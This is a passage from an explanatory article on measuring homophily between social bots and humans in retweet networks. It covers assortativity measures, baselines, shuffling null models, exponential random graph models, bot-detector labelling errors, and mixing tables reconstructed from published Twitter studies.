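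Karimi and Oliveira give a more extreme case, in which both the minority and the majority strongly favour the minority. Here r is exactly 0, which they regard as a failure to detect real mixing tendencies. If their figures described retweets, with bots as 10 percent of accounts, bots and humans would each give 31 percent of their retweets to bots. Bots would be unusually popular, but an account's type would not affect whom it retweeted. Whether 0 is the wrong answer depends on whether popularity with everyone should count as homophily. Coleman's index would also be 0 for both groups if its baseline were each group's share of retweets received. If the baseline were each group's share of accounts, the index would classify bots as homophilous and humans as heterophilous.

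### Adjusting for group size

Karimi and Oliveira's remedy is an adjusted version of r. Before applying Newman's formula, they divide each cell of the table by the shares of accounts belonging to the two types involved. This estimates what the table would look like if the types were equally numerous. For the retweet table:

| | Fraction of retweets | Divided by | Result | Rescaled to sum to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
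| Bot to bot | 0.06 | 0.1 × 0.1 | 6.00 | 0.657 |
| Bot to human | 0.14 | 0.1 × 0.9 | 1.56 | 0.170 |
| Human to bot | 0.06 | 0.9 × 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.073 |
| Human to human | 0.74 | 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.100 |

In the rescaled column, the same-type share is 0.757 and the baseline is 0.650, so adjusted r is 0.107 / 0.350, or about 0.30. Unlike r, it hardly changes when the platform cuts the bots' activity to a tenth, going from 0.30 to 0.32.

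The rescaling matters. Karimi and Oliveira's printed formula does not mention it, and without it the table would give 0.89. Their published results do depend on it, as their example from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, shows. Women are 6 percent of the accounts. The links are follower relationships, according to the Complexity Science Hub's *CSH study shows a better way of measuring homophily*, a summary from Karimi's institute. The network has 1,537,570 links, including 7,432 between women. Unadjusted r is 0.04, which suggests that gender makes almost no difference, while the published adjusted value is 0.15. Recalculating from the counts gives 0.15 with rescaling and 0.82 without it. (Anyone who repeats this should know that the published table seems to have swapped two columns. The r of 0.04 follows only if the 1,381,069 links listed as mixed are in fact links between men.)

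The adjustment can also change how we interpret a trend. Among computer scientists who wrote papers together, r by gender rose from 0.06 in 1980 to 0.10 in 2010, while adjusted r fell from 0.16 to 0.14 as the smaller group grew from 11 to 21 percent. Unadjusted r therefore suggests growing separation, and adjusted r does not. Similarly, if bots' share of accounts changed between two studies, r would probably change too.

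Mironov and Prokhorenkova object that adjusted r gives inconsistent values to completely separated networks and to neutral ones. Their proof uses the formula without rescaling. With rescaling, complete separation always gives 1 and neutral mixing always gives 0, so neither objection applies. For undirected networks, they propose a different measure, unbiased homophily, which depends only on the odds ratio when there are two types. They also prove that no measure for directed networks can have all the properties they consider desirable, such as rising whenever someone adds a same-type link and taking fixed values for neutral and completely separated networks. Retweet networks are directed, so any single measure of their homophily lacks at least one of these properties.

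Adjusted r depends on the proportion of accounts that are bots, which is often the least certain number in a study. If the bots in the invented table were 5 percent of accounts instead of 10, adjusted r would be 0.21. If they were 20 percent, it would be 0.37. Unadjusted r and the odds ratio would not change, because neither uses the number of accounts.

### Choosing a baseline

Much of the disagreement between measures comes from their baselines. Three baselines for the whole retweet table give three different results:

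| Baseline | Expected same-type share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Share of accounts, for sources and targets | 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82 | −0.02 |
| Share of activity for sources, share of accounts for targets | 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Share of activity for sources and targets | 0.2 × 0.12 + 0.8 × 0.88 = 0.728 | 0.26 |

Against the account-only baseline, the network is very slightly heterophilous because the bots are so active. They are 10 percent of the accounts but make 20 percent of the retweets. Most of their retweets go to humans, so their extra activity lowers the share of retweets between accounts of the same type, an effect few analysts would want to count as heterophily.

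The middle row is the baseline that Eminente and colleagues use, in which each account keeps its number of ties but chooses its partners at random from all accounts. They show that this baseline recovers the true preference exactly in a model like Karimi and Oliveira's, provided no second characteristic interferes. When the minority is 20 percent of accounts and the true preference is 0.6, their index is 0.60. The account-only baseline gives 0.67 because the majority's greater number of ties is counted as separation. For the same network, r would be 0.44.

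The bottom row is the baseline in r. It also accounts for how popular each type is, but popularity may itself be a result of homophily. Bots received 120 retweets, 60 of them from other bots. If those 60 were purchased, they raised the baseline, which hides part of the homophily. Humans gave only 7.5 percent of their retweets to bots. Measured against that figure, the bots' 30 percent is four times as high as expected instead of 2.5 times.

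Some studies use homophily to mean similarity in what accounts post, rather than in account type. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics in Large Language Model Agents* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analysed Chirper.ai, a platform on which every user is a language model. It found that agents' posts were on average 1.22 times as similar to those of others in their community as to those of random agents outside it. On a platform where all accounts are bots, the same-type share is always 1 and r is undefined, because its formula becomes 0 divided by 0.

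### Null models that keep each account's activity

The baseline in r uses the total activity of each type, but the activity of individual accounts can also limit which retweets are possible. Suppose that a single bot received all 120 of the retweets that went to bots and also made 100 of the bots' 200 retweets. The formula predicts 200 × 0.12 = 24 bot-to-bot retweets. But this bot cannot retweet itself, so its 120 incoming retweets must come from the 900 retweets made by other accounts, of which bots made 100. The expected number of bot-to-bot retweets is therefore 120 × 100 / 900, or about 13, and the observed 60 is 4.5 times the expected number instead of 2.5 times.

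Researchers deal with such constraints by computer simulation. They shuffle the recorded network many times while keeping each account's type, the number of retweets it makes and the number it receives. The usual procedure swaps the targets of pairs of retweets:

1. Pick two retweets at random, say A retweeting B and C retweeting D.
2. Exchange their targets, so that A retweets D and C retweets B.
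3. Undo the exchange if it makes an account retweet itself. In a network that counts each pair of accounts once, also undo it if it creates a tie that already exists.
4. Repeat until further swaps no longer change the mixing table systematically, which usually takes many times as many swaps as there are retweets.
5. Count the bot-to-bot retweets, then produce another shuffled network, until there are perhaps 1,000 of them.

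Each shuffled network is one that could have arisen if accounts had been just as active and popular but type had played no part. The z-score is the observed count minus the average shuffled count, divided by the standard deviation of the shuffled counts. For the invented table, if no account makes or receives a large share of the retweets, the shuffled networks would average 24 bot-to-bot retweets with a standard deviation of 4.1. The z-score is then (60 − 24) / 4.1, or about 8.8, far more than chance would produce. The row and column totals are fixed, so the bot-to-bot count determines the other three cells, and r would have the same z-score.

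A z-score depends on the amount of data as well as the strength of homophily. If the table had ten times as many retweets in the same proportions, r would still be 0.26 but z would be about 28. Cinelli and colleagues found an r by gender of only 0.025 in the Facebook network of Smith College, a women's college whose network included 29 men among 2,625 people, but the probability of getting an r that high by chance was below 1 in 100,000.

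The z-score also depends on whether the shuffling moves single retweets or whole ties, where a tie is all the retweets one account makes of another. Suppose that whenever an account in the invented table retweeted another, it did so 20 times. The 1,000 retweets would then be 50 ties: 3 from bots to bots, 7 from bots to humans, 3 from humans to bots and 37 from humans to humans. Shuffling whole ties predicts 1.2 bot-to-bot ties with a standard deviation of 0.93, so z drops from 8.8 to 1.9, although the table and its r are unchanged. Shuffling ties is better here because shuffling single retweets would count an automated script's repetitions as separate pieces of evidence.

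An alternative is to keep the network fixed and shuffle the labels, giving the "bot" label to a random 10 percent of accounts each time. This is the random colouring model in Saxena and colleagues' list. It preserves every group of accounts that retweet each other but removes the link between being a bot and being active. The randomly labelled "bots" would on average make 10 percent of the retweets instead of 20. Cinelli and colleagues suggest keeping both labels and numbers of ties fixed when studying gender in a social network, and shuffling the labels when the network's structure is a given, as with roads. High activity is part of what defines many bots, so swapping targets seems the better default for retweets.

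With either method, the average r in the shuffled networks need not be 0. In the wolf network it was −0.06 when Cinelli and colleagues shuffled the labels, probably because a wolf cannot have a tie with itself and so has one fewer possible partner of its own sex. Unlike r, the z-score accounts for the nonzero average.

### Separating type from topic, reciprocity and clustering

Swapping targets controls for activity and popularity, but not for splits by politics or topic, which can look like a split between bots and humans.

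To show how large this effect can be, Eminente and colleagues simulated a school of 60 students in which 92 percent of the Black students and 16 percent of the White students were women. The students had no racial preference but strongly preferred friends of their own gender. Only 23 percent of friendships crossed racial lines, compared with 49 percent expected by chance. An analysis of race alone would suggest that the students avoided each other on racial grounds. Their formula shows that this induced separation disappears when the second characteristic is unrelated to the first, or when people have no preference about it.

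The same reasoning applies to bots that cluster on one side of an election. One remedy is to allow a swap only when the two targets are on the same side. Each account then keeps the number of retweets it gave to each side, so any remaining surplus of bot-to-bot retweets cannot come from politics. Another remedy is to estimate the preferences for account type and political side together. In Eminente and colleagues' model, the probability of a tie is proportional to the product of one term for each characteristic. They fitted it to friendships in 139 European school classes, and in every class it fitted better than a model with only migration background. In the 69 classes where their simple version was adequate, leaving out sex inflated the apparent preference based on migration background, and more so where sex and migration background were more closely related.

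If A retweets B, B is more likely to retweet A (reciprocity), and accounts that retweet the same third account often retweet each other (clustering). When a few ties between bots lead to many more in this way, the surplus in the mixing table overstates the role of account type. Separating these patterns from homophily requires other tools, because swapping targets destroys them.

Exponential random graph models can, at least in principle. They assign a probability to the whole network based on counts of its features:

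P(network) = exp(θ₁g₁ + θ₂g₂ + …) / κ

Each g is a count, such as the number of ties, bot-to-bot ties, reciprocated ties or closed triangles. The analyst estimates each coefficient θ, and κ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A coefficient is the change in the log-odds of a tie when that tie adds one to the count and the rest of the network stays the same. With a bot-to-bot coefficient of 0.7, for example, a tie between two bots would have about twice the odds (e^0.7 ≈ 2.0) of an otherwise comparable tie from a bot to a human. Goodreau, Kitts and Morris applied these models to adolescents' friendships in a 2009 study that Karimi and Oliveira cite.

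Software estimates these models' coefficients by simulating many networks, which is slow when there are hundreds of thousands of accounts. Models that include a simple count of triangles often fail because the simulated networks end up almost empty or almost complete, so researchers usually give each additional shared partner less weight. The standard form also records only whether a tie exists, not how many retweets it represents. Sometimes no model can separate the effects of account type and reciprocity, for example when the only reciprocated ties in a network are among fifty coordinated bots that all retweet one another.

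### Which measure answers which question

The same-type share and the E-I index are useful only for comparing networks with nearly identical proportions of bots and humans, and nearly identical activity. The other measures are suited to different questions, so a study may need several of them. If the study publishes the four counts and the number of accounts of each type, readers can calculate everything below except the last two rows, which require the network itself.

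| Question | Measure | Invented table |
|---|---|---|
| Whom do bots mostly retweet? | Shares in the bots' row | 70 percent humans |
| Do bots and humans choose targets differently, regardless of how active or popular each type is? | Odds ratio | 5.3 |
| How far does each type keep to itself, given whom everyone retweets? | Coleman's index for each group | 0.20 for bots, 0.38 for humans |
| How separated is the network as a whole? | r, with its attainable range | 0.26, between −0.18 and 0.71 |
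| Would mixing look alike in networks with different proportions of bots? | Adjusted r, if the proportion is well known | 0.30 |
| Could chance produce the pattern, given each account's activity? | z-score from swapping targets | 8.8, or 1.9 if each tie is 20 repeated retweets |
| Does type still matter after allowing for reciprocity and clustering? | Exponential random graph model | Not calculable from the table |

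## Labelling accounts, and how labelling errors change the result

Researchers identify bots by having people inspect accounts, running software that scores them, or relying on the platform's suspensions. These methods often label the same account differently, so every real mixing table contains mistakes. Random mistakes make homophily look weaker than it is. Mistakes that depend on whom an account interacts with can also exaggerate homophily, or make it look like heterophily.

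### Annotators, detectors and suspensions

For *An in-depth characterisation of Bots and Humans on Twitter* (Gilani, Farahbakhsh and colleagues, 2017), four undergraduates spent a month reviewing accounts by hand and labelled 1,525 as bots and 2,010 as humans. They saw each account's profile, how often it posted, whether it replied to anyone and which apps it posted from. All four reviewed every account and settled disagreements by discussion. The researchers then ran the same accounts through BotOrNot, an early version of the detector now called Botometer.

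| Followers | All four annotators agreed | BotOrNot matched the final label |
|---|---|---|
| More than 9 million | 96% | 46% |
| About 1 million | 86% | 59% |
| About 100,000 | 81% | 43% |
| About 1,000 | 93% | 44% |

Over all the accounts, BotOrNot matched about 47 percent of the labels. Calling every account human would have matched 57 percent.

Part of this gap comes from different definitions of a bot. The annotators counted any account that consistently used automation as a bot, including those of CNN and BBC World, whereas the bot examples used to train BotOrNot's first version were mainly spam accounts from 2009 and 2010. The annotators may also have been wrong even when they agreed, since all four may have trusted the same misleading clue. For example, a missing profile picture or digits in a username can make a person look like a bot.

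Botometer is a random forest, a large set of decision trees that each vote "bot" or "human". The trees use more than 1,000 features of an account's profile, posts, timing and social network. In early versions, the score was the fraction of trees that voted "bot". Many users took a score of 0.7 to mean a 70 percent chance that the account was a bot, according to *Social Bots* (2023), by Botometer's builders Yang, Varol and colleagues. Version 3 therefore added a separate estimate of that probability, which starts from the assumption that 15 percent of accounts are bots.

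Developers usually report a detector's accuracy as the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen bot scores higher than a randomly chosen human. *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media* cites an AUC of 0.99 for version 4 of Botometer. Detectors can do much worse on unfamiliar accounts. Yang and colleagues describe an experiment that trained classifiers on one labelled dataset and tested them on others. Many AUCs were low, and some fell below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. A test quoted in *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* found that version 2 of Botometer recognised over 90 percent of the bots in most datasets but only 2.75 percent of one type of bot. It also flagged fewer than 10 percent of the bots identified by another detector, DeBot.

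In a mixing table, each account must be either a bot or a human, so researchers choose a cut-off score and label every account above it a bot. Published studies have used cut-offs of 0.43, 0.5 and 0.76.

Suspensions are an imperfect way to label bots, even though platforms have data that outsiders can't see. Platforms also suspend people who break the rules, and they miss many bots. Gilani and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers ran 120 bots on Twitter for 30 days, and Twitter suspended only 38 of them.

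### The dispute over false positives

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested Botometer's version 3 on accounts whose type should have been easy to establish. The humans included members of the US Congress and the German parliament, and most of the bots openly said they were bots. The test also used a labelled dataset from Botometer's developers. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser collected scores daily for three months in 2019, weighted the sample so that 15 percent of accounts were bots, and applied the 0.76 cut-off from a study of the 2017 German election. Only 59 percent of the flagged accounts were bots, and the cut-off caught 20 percent of all the bots. Scores also changed over time, and 27 percent of the English-language bots crossed the cut-off at least once, which changed their label.

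Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, repeated the German election study, which had classified 9.9 percent of the parties' followers as bots. With the same cut-off, Botometer flagged 51.8 percent in May 2019. They inspected 109 of the flagged accounts by hand and found no bots. More than a fifth had posted only one tweet.

They then checked accounts from a study of tweets about vaccines, which had counted 197,971 accounts as bots. Of the 121 they could examine, 116 showed no sign of automation. Many belonged to doctors, public health researchers and health organisations. Five used some automation, such as a feed of science job openings, but none spread anti-vaccine claims.

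Gallwitz and Kreil checked only flagged accounts, so they couldn't tell how many bots Botometer missed, and a careful bot might have passed their manual inspection. Of the 132 accounts they drew from the vaccine study, 11 no longer existed and may have been bots. Even if all 11 were, only 16 of the 132, or 12 percent, would have been automated.

The effect of a false positive on a retweet network's mixing table depends on how many interactions the account has. Someone who has tweeted once contributes almost nothing, but a doctor who retweets vaccine news every day may contribute hundreds of interactions.

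Botometer's developers questioned whether the German politicians' accounts were all purely human, since some may use automation. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked the 27 politicians who scored above 0.76 and found one account that used automation, to copy its owner's Facebook posts to Twitter. Most of the others had been inactive. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser also acknowledge that Botometer version 4 performs better and addresses some of their criticisms.

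By 2023 the builders' advice included much of what the critics wanted. Yang and colleagues warn against a single arbitrary cut-off and say that the most accurate approach is to label accounts from the conversation under study and train a classifier on them. Where that is impractical, they suggest comparing the distributions of scores in different groups. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser reject this comparison because datasets with the same proportion of bots can have quite different distributions. A distribution of scores also can't be used to fill a mixing table. A researcher could instead correlate the scores of the two accounts in each retweet, which avoids the cut-off but keeps any errors in the scores.

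### Random errors weaken homophily

The effect of random mistakes depends on a method's *sensitivity*, the fraction of bots that it labels as bots, and its *specificity*, the fraction of humans that it labels as humans. Suppose bots make 20 percent of retweets and receive 20 percent, the true assortativity coefficient r is 0.40, and a detector has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9.

Each account has the value 1 if it is a bot and 0 if it is human. The covariance between the values at the two ends of a retweet measures how strongly bots at one end tend to be paired with bots at the other. When bots make up the same share p of sources and targets, r equals this covariance divided by p(1 − p).

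A bot has an 80 percent chance of getting a "bot" label and a human has a 10 percent chance. The labels therefore preserve only 0.7 of the difference between bots and humans, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. If errors have nothing to do with ties, this loss occurs independently at each end of a retweet, so the covariance shrinks by 0.7 squared, or 0.49:

1. The true covariance is 0.40 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.064.
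2. The measured covariance is 0.49 × 0.064 = 0.031.
3. The apparent share of bots is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24, because the detector flags more humans than it misses bots.
4. The measured r is 0.031 / (0.24 × 0.76) = 0.17.

With correct labels, 1,000 retweets divide into 104 of bots by bots, 96 of humans by bots, 96 of bots by humans and 704 of humans by humans. With the measured labels, the counts are 89, 151, 151 and 609. The odds ratio falls from 7.9 to 2.4, so labelling errors distort it even though it doesn't depend on how active each type of account is.

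The same detector lowers the measured r more when bots are rarer. If bots made and received only 5 percent of retweets, a true r of 0.40 would appear as 0.08. Two studies using this detector could therefore report values of 0.17 and 0.08 for networks with equal homophily.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's results imply a sensitivity of 0.2 and a specificity of about 0.98. If bots made up 15 percent of sources and targets, labelling errors at those rates would shrink an r of 0.40 to about 0.03. Using suspensions as labels would also hide most of the homophily. If Twitter suspended 38 of every 120 bots and no humans, an r of 0.40 with 20 percent bots would appear as 0.11.

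In *Estimating group properties in online social networks with a classifier* (2018), Berry, Sirianni and colleagues found a similar loss in simulations. They built networks of 10,000 people in which 20 percent belonged to a minority and everyone strongly preferred their own group. They then mislabelled 20 percent of each group. Coleman's index averaged 0.42 with the true labels and about 0.07 after the mislabelling, an average error of −0.35. Tripling the sample hardly changed this error, because a larger sample contains the same proportion of wrong labels.

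### Correcting for known error rates

An analyst who knows the error rates can reverse the calculation. In the example above, subtracting the 0.10 false positive rate from the apparent bot share of 0.24 and dividing by 0.7 gives the true share, 0.20. Dividing the measured covariance by 0.49 gives 0.064, which brings r back to 0.40. Berry and colleagues make the same correction with matrices. One matrix lists the probability that a member of each group gets each label, and its inverse turns measured group sizes into true ones. A larger matrix does this for ties. In their simulations, the corrected homophily estimates had an average error of 0.005 and a standard deviation of 0.136, and about 98 percent of them were closer to the truth than the best uncorrected ones.

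Correcting for labelling errors makes estimates noisier. With a 20 percent error rate, the variance of a corrected group share is 1 / 0.6², or 2.78, times that of the uncorrected share. With a 10 percent error rate, it is 1.56 times as high. The increase is larger for ties, because the labels of both accounts have to be corrected. When 30 percent of labels were wrong, corrected estimates of the share of ties within a group were less accurate overall than uncorrected ones.

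The correction is also sensitive to mistakes in the error rates. If the analyst in the example assumed a specificity of 0.95 when it was really 0.90, the corrected r would be 0.29 instead of 0.40. The correction can even give a negative share of bots. This happens in the vaccine study, where Botometer flagged 3.8 percent of accounts, if we assume that 5 percent of humans are falsely labelled as bots.

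### Errors that follow the ties

The correction assumes that labelling errors are unrelated to an account's ties, but in real networks errors often cluster. According to *Hateful People or Hateful Bots* (2019), Botometer's scores for Arabic accounts were off by an average of 1.14 points on a scale from 0 to 5. If a network contains both an Arabic and an English conversation, many of the wrong labels may fall on Arabic accounts that retweet each other.

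One wrong label on a popular account can also affect the result more than hundreds on minor accounts. Gallwitz and Kreil show that in January 2021 Botometer's website gave bot-like scores to the accounts of Reuters, Bernie Sanders and the US president. Whether Reuters is a bot depends on the definition, but its label determines whether every retweet it receives counts as a retweet of a bot or of a human.

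The table below shows what such errors could do to the invented network of 1,000 retweets from the previous section, where r was 0.26.

| Error | Bot to bot | Bot to human | Human to bot | Human to human | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 140 | 60 | 740 | 0.26 |
| Misses a ring of bots that made all 60 bot-to-bot retweets and no others | 0 | 140 | 60 | 800 | −0.09 |
| Labels as a bot one news account that bots retweeted 20 times and humans 300 times | 80 | 120 | 360 | 440 | −0.03 |
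| Misses several bots that made 70 retweets, all of humans | 60 | 70 | 60 | 810 | 0.41 |

Mislabelling the news account adds one error among perhaps hundreds of accounts, so it would barely change the detector's accuracy. But it would change r from clearly positive to slightly negative.

Berry, Sirianni and colleagues (2020) found in *Going beyond accuracy* that models with similar accuracy can make very different errors when used to estimate homophily. They simulated networks of 4,000 people, used several models to predict each person's group, and then estimated the average share of a group member's contacts who belong to the same group. Three models had AUCs between 0.846 and 0.853, but the average bias in their homophily estimates ranged from 0.8 to 17.6 percent.

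The worst model used only each person's own characteristics, although in the simulation a person's group also depended on their contacts. Its mistakes therefore clustered in parts of the network, and it underestimated homophily. In another simulation, where a person's group depended on their contacts in a different way, the same kind of model overestimated homophily by 11.4 percent. You can't tell the direction of the bias from the detector's accuracy.

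### Detectors that look at neighbours

Many recent bot detectors are graph neural networks, which combine an account's features with those of the accounts it is connected to. This works well if bots mostly connect to other bots. But if a study then uses these labels to measure homophily, part of the homophily it finds may come from the detector.

For example, suppose a detector averages the scores of two connected accounts and labels accounts scoring above 0.5 as bots. If the accounts score 0.6 and 0.2 separately, one would be labelled a bot and the other human. Their average is 0.4, so the detector labels both human, and a mixed tie becomes a same-type tie. If the accounts have no other connections, they will always get the same label.

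Wu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *BotSCL*, tested how much these detectors rely on neighbours being alike. They gradually removed the follow ties between bots and humans (mixed ties) from two sets of labelled Twitter accounts, TwiBot-20 and TwiBot-22. The accuracy of all four detectors they tried rose steadily. Once no mixed ties remained, the four performed almost equally well, which suggests that they differed mainly in how well they coped with those ties. The method can't be used in practice, because removing mixed ties requires already knowing which accounts are bots.

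Ye and colleagues found the same weakness. A common graph neural network was less accurate for bots whose neighbours were mostly human, and a simpler network that ignored neighbours beat it on all three of their datasets, with 78.6 percent accuracy against 72.9 percent on TwiBot-20. Missing these bots is the error in the last row of the table above, which raised r from 0.26 to 0.41.

Wu and colleagues also published the same-type share of each group's follow ties, which they read as evidence that bots tend to be heterophilous. TwiBot records two relations, "follower" and "following". The shares are easier to interpret when bots and humans are side by side:

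| Dataset and relation | Bots' ties that go to bots | Humans' ties that go to bots | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwiBot-20, follower | 29.0% | 18.6% | 1.8 |
| TwiBot-20, following | 75.3% | 66.4% | 1.5 |
| TwiBot-22, follower | 16.6% | 12.0% | 1.5 |
| TwiBot-22, following | 6.3% | 3.8% | 1.7 |

In all four rows, bots were somewhat more likely than humans to have ties to bots. The share of bots' ties that went to bots ranged from 6 to 75 percent, but much of this variation reflects how many bots each dataset contains and how often everyone connects to them. Bots are 56 percent of the labelled accounts in TwiBot-20 and 14 percent in TwiBot-22. Both datasets show mild homophily when measured by the odds ratio.

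These are follow ties, and bots may retweet quite different accounts from those they follow. TwiBot-22 also has labels for all of its million accounts, far more than people could check by hand, so labelling software may have created some of the similarity. Other datasets give very different results. On a scale from 0 (ties are unrelated to account type) to 1 (complete separation), Ye and colleagues report 0.11 for TwiBot-20, 0.21 for MGTAB-22 and 0.98 for a dataset from 2015.

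### Accounts run by language models

Most of the accuracy figures above are for bots from before language models could write convincing posts. Yang and colleagues reported in 2023 that operators had begun using AI tools to improve their bots, which made detection harder. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), a review, lists evolving concealment techniques among the field's main problems.

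Such accounts may be hard to detect because a language model can easily vary some of the text features that detectors use. For traditional spam bots, the most informative features that Yang and colleagues list include variation in adjective use and vocabulary diversity. The sentiment of tweets helped identify social spam bots, which attack or support politicians. When these features become less useful, detectors have to rely more on timing, profile data and connections, and relying on connections increases the risk of building homophily into the labels.

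Detectors may also miss language-model bots in groups. The unlabelled AI agents on Bluesky that posed as a nurse and a co-parenting father were talking to each other. A detector that took both for people would record a conversation between bots as one between humans, the error in the second row of the table of errors. An old detector's published accuracy is therefore a poor guide to a network collected in 2026, and the error rates used to correct the result have to be measured on accounts in that network.

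### Checks to run

The easiest check is to rebuild the mixing table with several cut-offs, as Yang and colleagues recommend. For Botometer scores, 0.43, 0.5 and 0.76 cover the range in the studies above. Some variation in r is normal, because each cut-off has its own sensitivity and specificity. If r changes from positive to negative, the data don't establish whether bots are homophilous. Using a second detector is a stronger test, because errors in a single score affect the results at every cut-off. *Insights into elections*, for example, labelled accounts in tweets about the 2018 US midterm elections with Botometer, DeBot and Bot-hunter.

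Researchers should also label the most connected accounts by hand. If the top 200 accounts receive half of all retweets, checking them establishes whether the retweeted account is a bot or a human for half the retweets in the table. The accounts that retweet most should be hand-labelled too, because their labels determine which row their retweets are counted in.

Researchers can estimate r without a detector by drawing random retweets and labelling the accounts at both ends. Berry and colleagues found that sampling ties gave more accurate results than sampling accounts for the same amount of labelling. If the true r is 0.40 and bots are 20 percent of sources and targets, 400 independent retweets give a standard error of about 0.06, which is enough to distinguish 0.40 from the 0.17 that the imperfect detector produced. This requires labelling at most 800 accounts, less than a quarter of the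 number that Gilani and colleagues' four students labelled in a month. Researchers can also use the sample to check whether the detector's mistakes cluster along ties.

Researchers should also compare their results with those from a detector that ignores an account's neighbours. BotometerLite, a simplified version of Botometer, uses only profile data. It is less accurate, but it works on archived tweets because Twitter's data included the author's profile with every tweet. If measured homophily (r) is much higher with a neighbour-based detector, that detector may have created the difference.

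Some network information helps. Adding the number of ties to Berry and colleagues' simplest model cut its bias from 17.6 to 3.2 percent. Their most successful approach also used characteristics of an account's contacts, but it learned how those characteristics relate to type from labelled members of the same network. A detector trained on a different network, or designed to assume that neighbours are alike, lacks this safeguard.

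*Studying Fake News Spreading, Polarisation Dynamics, and Manipulation by Bots* (2021) reports that Rauchfleisch and Kaiser also advise researchers to measure how well the detector agrees with human labellers, repeat the scoring over time, check that the detector suits the language, and share the account IDs. Without the IDs, nobody else can check the labels. Gallwitz and Kreil could examine the vaccine study only because its researchers sent them the list of flagged accounts, and they report that most of the other researchers they contacted were reluctant to share theirs.

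## What studies found about who retweets and mentions whom

Measurements of how bots and people mix on Twitter range from strong homophily to almost none. The data come from 2015 to 2020, so they may not describe X today. Most of the studies published shares or ratios, which are sometimes enough to rebuild the mixing table. All the odds ratios and values of r below were calculated from these rebuilt tables, not reported by the studies, and they include the effects of any labelling errors in the original data.

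### Bots that mostly retweet bots

Gilani and colleagues found the strongest homophily. Their hand-labelled sample of 1,525 bots and 2,010 humans from April 2016 overrepresents celebrities. They report that:

- bots retweeted other bots more than 3 times as often as they retweeted humans
- humans retweeted other humans more than twice as often as they retweeted bots
- bots received 1.5 times as many retweets as humans

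These ratios are enough to rebuild the whole mixing table if they count retweets within one closed set of accounts, and if "more than 3" and "more than twice" mean exactly 3 and 2. Let x be the number of times bots retweeted humans, and y the number of times humans retweeted bots:

1. Bots retweeted bots 3x times, and humans retweeted humans 2y times.
2. Bots therefore received 3x + y retweets, and humans received x + 2y.
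3. Bots received 1.5 times as many, so 3x + y = 1.5(x + 2y), which gives x = 1.33y.

Scaled to 1,000 retweets, the table is:

| | Target: bot | Target: human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Source: bot** | 480 | 160 | 640 |
| **Source: human** | 120 | 240 | 360 |
| **Total** | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The odds ratio is 6 and r is 0.41. If the true ratios were 3.5 and 2.5, r would be 0.48.

Two other figures in the paper suggest that the closed-set assumption is reasonable. The average bot retweeted 2.2 times as much as the average human, which would mean bots made about 63 percent of the labelled accounts' retweets, close to the 64 percent in the table. This check is rough because the 2.2 also covers retweets of unlabelled accounts. The paper also reports that humans with over 9 million followers received 24 times as many retweets per tweet as bots in the same follower range. Bots could hardly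 have received 1.5 times as many retweets as humans if everyone's retweets counted, so the 1.5 must come from a narrower count, most likely of retweets by the labelled accounts.

The 480 bot-to-bot retweets probably have more than one cause. Gilani and colleagues count organisations that automate their posts as bots, so their most-followed bots include CNN, Fox News, MTV and the broadcaster Al Arabiya. They also list Al Arabiya's Egyptian account, which has about a million followers, as a bot. Whenever one of the two Al Arabiya accounts retweets the other, it adds a bot-to-bot retweet to the table, even though the company is only promoting its own channel. Among accounts with about 1,000 followers, the researchers found that bots typically belonged to botnets, groups of bots that systematically promote each other. Both kinds of retweeting count as homophily, but suspending botnets would affect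 only the second.

Bots also retweeted other bots in a much larger sample that did not favour celebrities. In *Online Human-Bot Interactions*, Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017) monitored about 10 percent of public tweets for three months from October 2015. They gave a bot score between 0 and 1 to each of the 14 million English-language accounts that had posted at least 90 times in that period. Accounts scoring above 0.8, which they call simple bots, mostly retweeted accounts that scored around 0.8. Accounts scoring between 0.5 and 0.7, which they call sophisticated bots, also retweeted humans.

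Those results are distributions of scores, so they can't be turned into four counts or an r. The detector may also have created some of the similarity. It used over a thousand features, some of which describe the accounts that a user retweets and mentions, such as their language and popularity. Varol and colleagues found that these features were strong predictors. Like other detectors that look at neighbours, it may therefore give an account that retweets bots a higher bot score partly because of those retweets.

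### Bots that mostly retweet people

Studies of political events usually find that most of what bots retweet comes from humans. Stella, Ferrara and De Domenico (2018), in *Bots increase exposure to negative and inflammatory content in online social systems*, studied the referendum on Catalan independence of 1 October 2017. They collected about 3.6 million tweets by 523,000 users between 22 September and 3 October, using search terms such as #Catalonia and #votarem. A classifier based on account profiles labelled nearly a third of the users as bots.

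Their first figure divides all interactions (retweets, mentions and replies together) into shares of 76, 3, 19 and 2 percent. According to the caption, the 19 percent went from bots to humans, and the 76 percent is clearly between humans. The other two shares are probably 3 percent from humans to bots and 2 percent from bots to bots. If so, bots made 21 percent of the interactions and received 5 percent, and r is 0.08. Because the shares are rounded, r could be from 0.04 to 0.12.

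If the two smallest shares are swapped, r is 0.15 and the odds ratio rises from 2.7 to 6, the same as in the reconstruction from Gilani and colleagues' data. Another part of the figure slightly favours this second reading. It shows that bots produced 22.1 percent of retweets and a larger share of mentions and replies, so their share of all interactions should be at least 22 percent. The second reading gives 22 percent and the first gives 21 percent. But the two sets of figures may not match exactly if the researchers dropped interactions whose target had no label.

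On either reading, an r of 0.08 or 0.15 looks close to neutral partly because so few interactions went to bots. If bots make 21 percent of interactions and receive 5 percent, r cannot exceed 0.33. Bots directed about 10 percent of their interactions to bots and the rest to humans, while humans directed about 4 percent to bots, so bots were more than twice as likely as humans to choose a bot.

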